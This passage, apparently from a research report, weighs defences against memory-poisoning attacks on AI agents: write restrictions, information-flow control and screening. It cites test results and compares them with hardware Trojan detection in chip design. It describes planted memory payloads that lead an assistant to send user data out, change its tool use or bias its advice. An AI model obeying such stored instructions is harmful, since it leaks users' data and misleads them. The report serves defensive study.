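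Leong reports no loss of usefulness, since the agents still completed all the harmless tasks. But those tasks can hardly have depended on stored facts, since two of the models made up the rules they could no longer read. Piet and colleagues found that an assistant without any memory averaged 18% on the seven kinds of task with Gemini and 14% with GPT-5-mini.

In Leong's tests, the undefended attack failed in all 100 runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and all 100 on Claude Haiku 4.5, so these models may seem not to need such a defence. Sonnet didn't store the instruction, and Haiku stored a warning about it instead. The 95% confidence interval for the attack's success rate on each model runs from zero to 3.7%.

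That interval applies only to this attack. All 100 runs used the same document and final request, with settings meant to make the model's output repeatable. In *Hidden in Memory*, Sonnet 4.6 stored most of the false conversational memories, so zero in 100 runs with one document is weak evidence about other documents.

### The cost when there is no attack

Most conversations contain no attack, so a defence's effect on harmless conversations matters more to most users than its success rate against attacks. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) measured this effect for four defences, using 255 questions about long, harmless conversations and running each test three times. One defence searched for suspicious phrases, and another blocked text that didn't come from the user. The other two used a language model, one to screen text before storage and the other to screen memories after retrieval.

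None of the four defences measurably reduced accuracy, although the experiment could have missed a loss of a few percentage points. Screening before storage used 1.5% more tokens, screening after retrieval used 3.0% more, and all four defences together used 4.5% more.

The retrieval screen did some harm that the accuracy figures didn't show. It withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of the questions, and a review of 50 withheld memories found a good reason to withhold only two. Twenty-six of the other 48 were relevant to the question. In three of those cases, the agent gave a wrong answer where the undefended agent had been right.

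The defence closest to "no untrusted writes" was the check on where text came from, but it never blocked anything, because the software treated every line of the test conversations as the user's. The small drawbacks Bhowmik reports are therefore not evidence about the effects of restricting memory by source. The task scores from Piet and colleagues are better evidence, and in those results two kinds of task failed completely.

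### Fewer hiding places in a chip

The closest equivalent in chip design is to build circuits with fewer rare nets, which leaves fewer places to hide a Trojan. Suppose a circuit should output 1 when A and D are both 1 and at least one of B and C is 1. One design checks whether A, C and D are all 1 and whether A, B and D are all 1, then outputs 1 if either check succeeds. The net carrying each check's result is 1 for only one random input in eight. Another design first checks whether C and D are both 1 or B and D are both 1, and only then checks A. Its rarest net is the output itself, which is 1 for three inputs in 16.

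*Design for Trust utilizing Rareness Reduction* finds that making a circuit smaller usually has this effect. In five designs with 10,000 to 300,000 gates, reducing the area by 5–12% removed 3–12% of the nets with a rareness below 0.1. MERO then generated its tests 6–14% faster, and TARMAC 18–28% faster. On the largest design, a digital signature circuit, both methods also detected more Trojans. The choice of components also matters, since the tests can find far more Trojans in one type of adder than in another.

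The smaller chip does the same job, whereas a restricted assistant loses some functions. But at least 88% of the rare nets remained, so the designer still has to test for Trojans. Hiding a circuit's function behind a secret key also reduces rareness, but in an earlier study this more drastic method increased the area by 32% and had a performance overhead of 56%.

### What restrictions leave for screening

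The evidence that restrictions prevent data theft is much stronger than the evidence for screening. In Piet and colleagues' tests, information-flow control stopped every attack on all five topics. A screen can miss any payload whose topic isn't on its list.

Screening is more useful for stores that already existed when the restrictions began. Restricting new writes doesn't remove payloads that are already stored, and information-flow control works only if old entries have labels. If the developer labels them all clean, a dormant payload can still make the assistant send data out, but labeling them all tainted stops the assistant from sending email in any session that retrieves one. A screen could help the developer decide which old entries to trust, although any payload it missed would be labeled clean.

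Screening can also look for payloads that send nothing. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) describes planted memories that change which tools an agent uses, or in what order, across many later tasks. A ban on outgoing email wouldn't stop these memories, or ones that bias the assistant's advice. In the paper, keeping memories with different roles apart reduced the tool-use attacks but didn't eliminate them.

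Allowing the agent to store only text from user messages would stop many of these payloads. It would not stop a payload in an attacker's document that the user pastes into the chat, because the pasted text becomes part of a user message.

There is no data on how restrictions would affect real users, because the tests used invented task mixes and simulated assistants. Screening has not been tried even in simulation. Its detection rates are calculated from experiments on other questions, and nobody has measured its false alarms on real memory stores. A practical next step would be to test both on the same agent. Piet and colleagues have published the code for their assistant, which already includes planted payloads, sensitive topics and harmless tasks.
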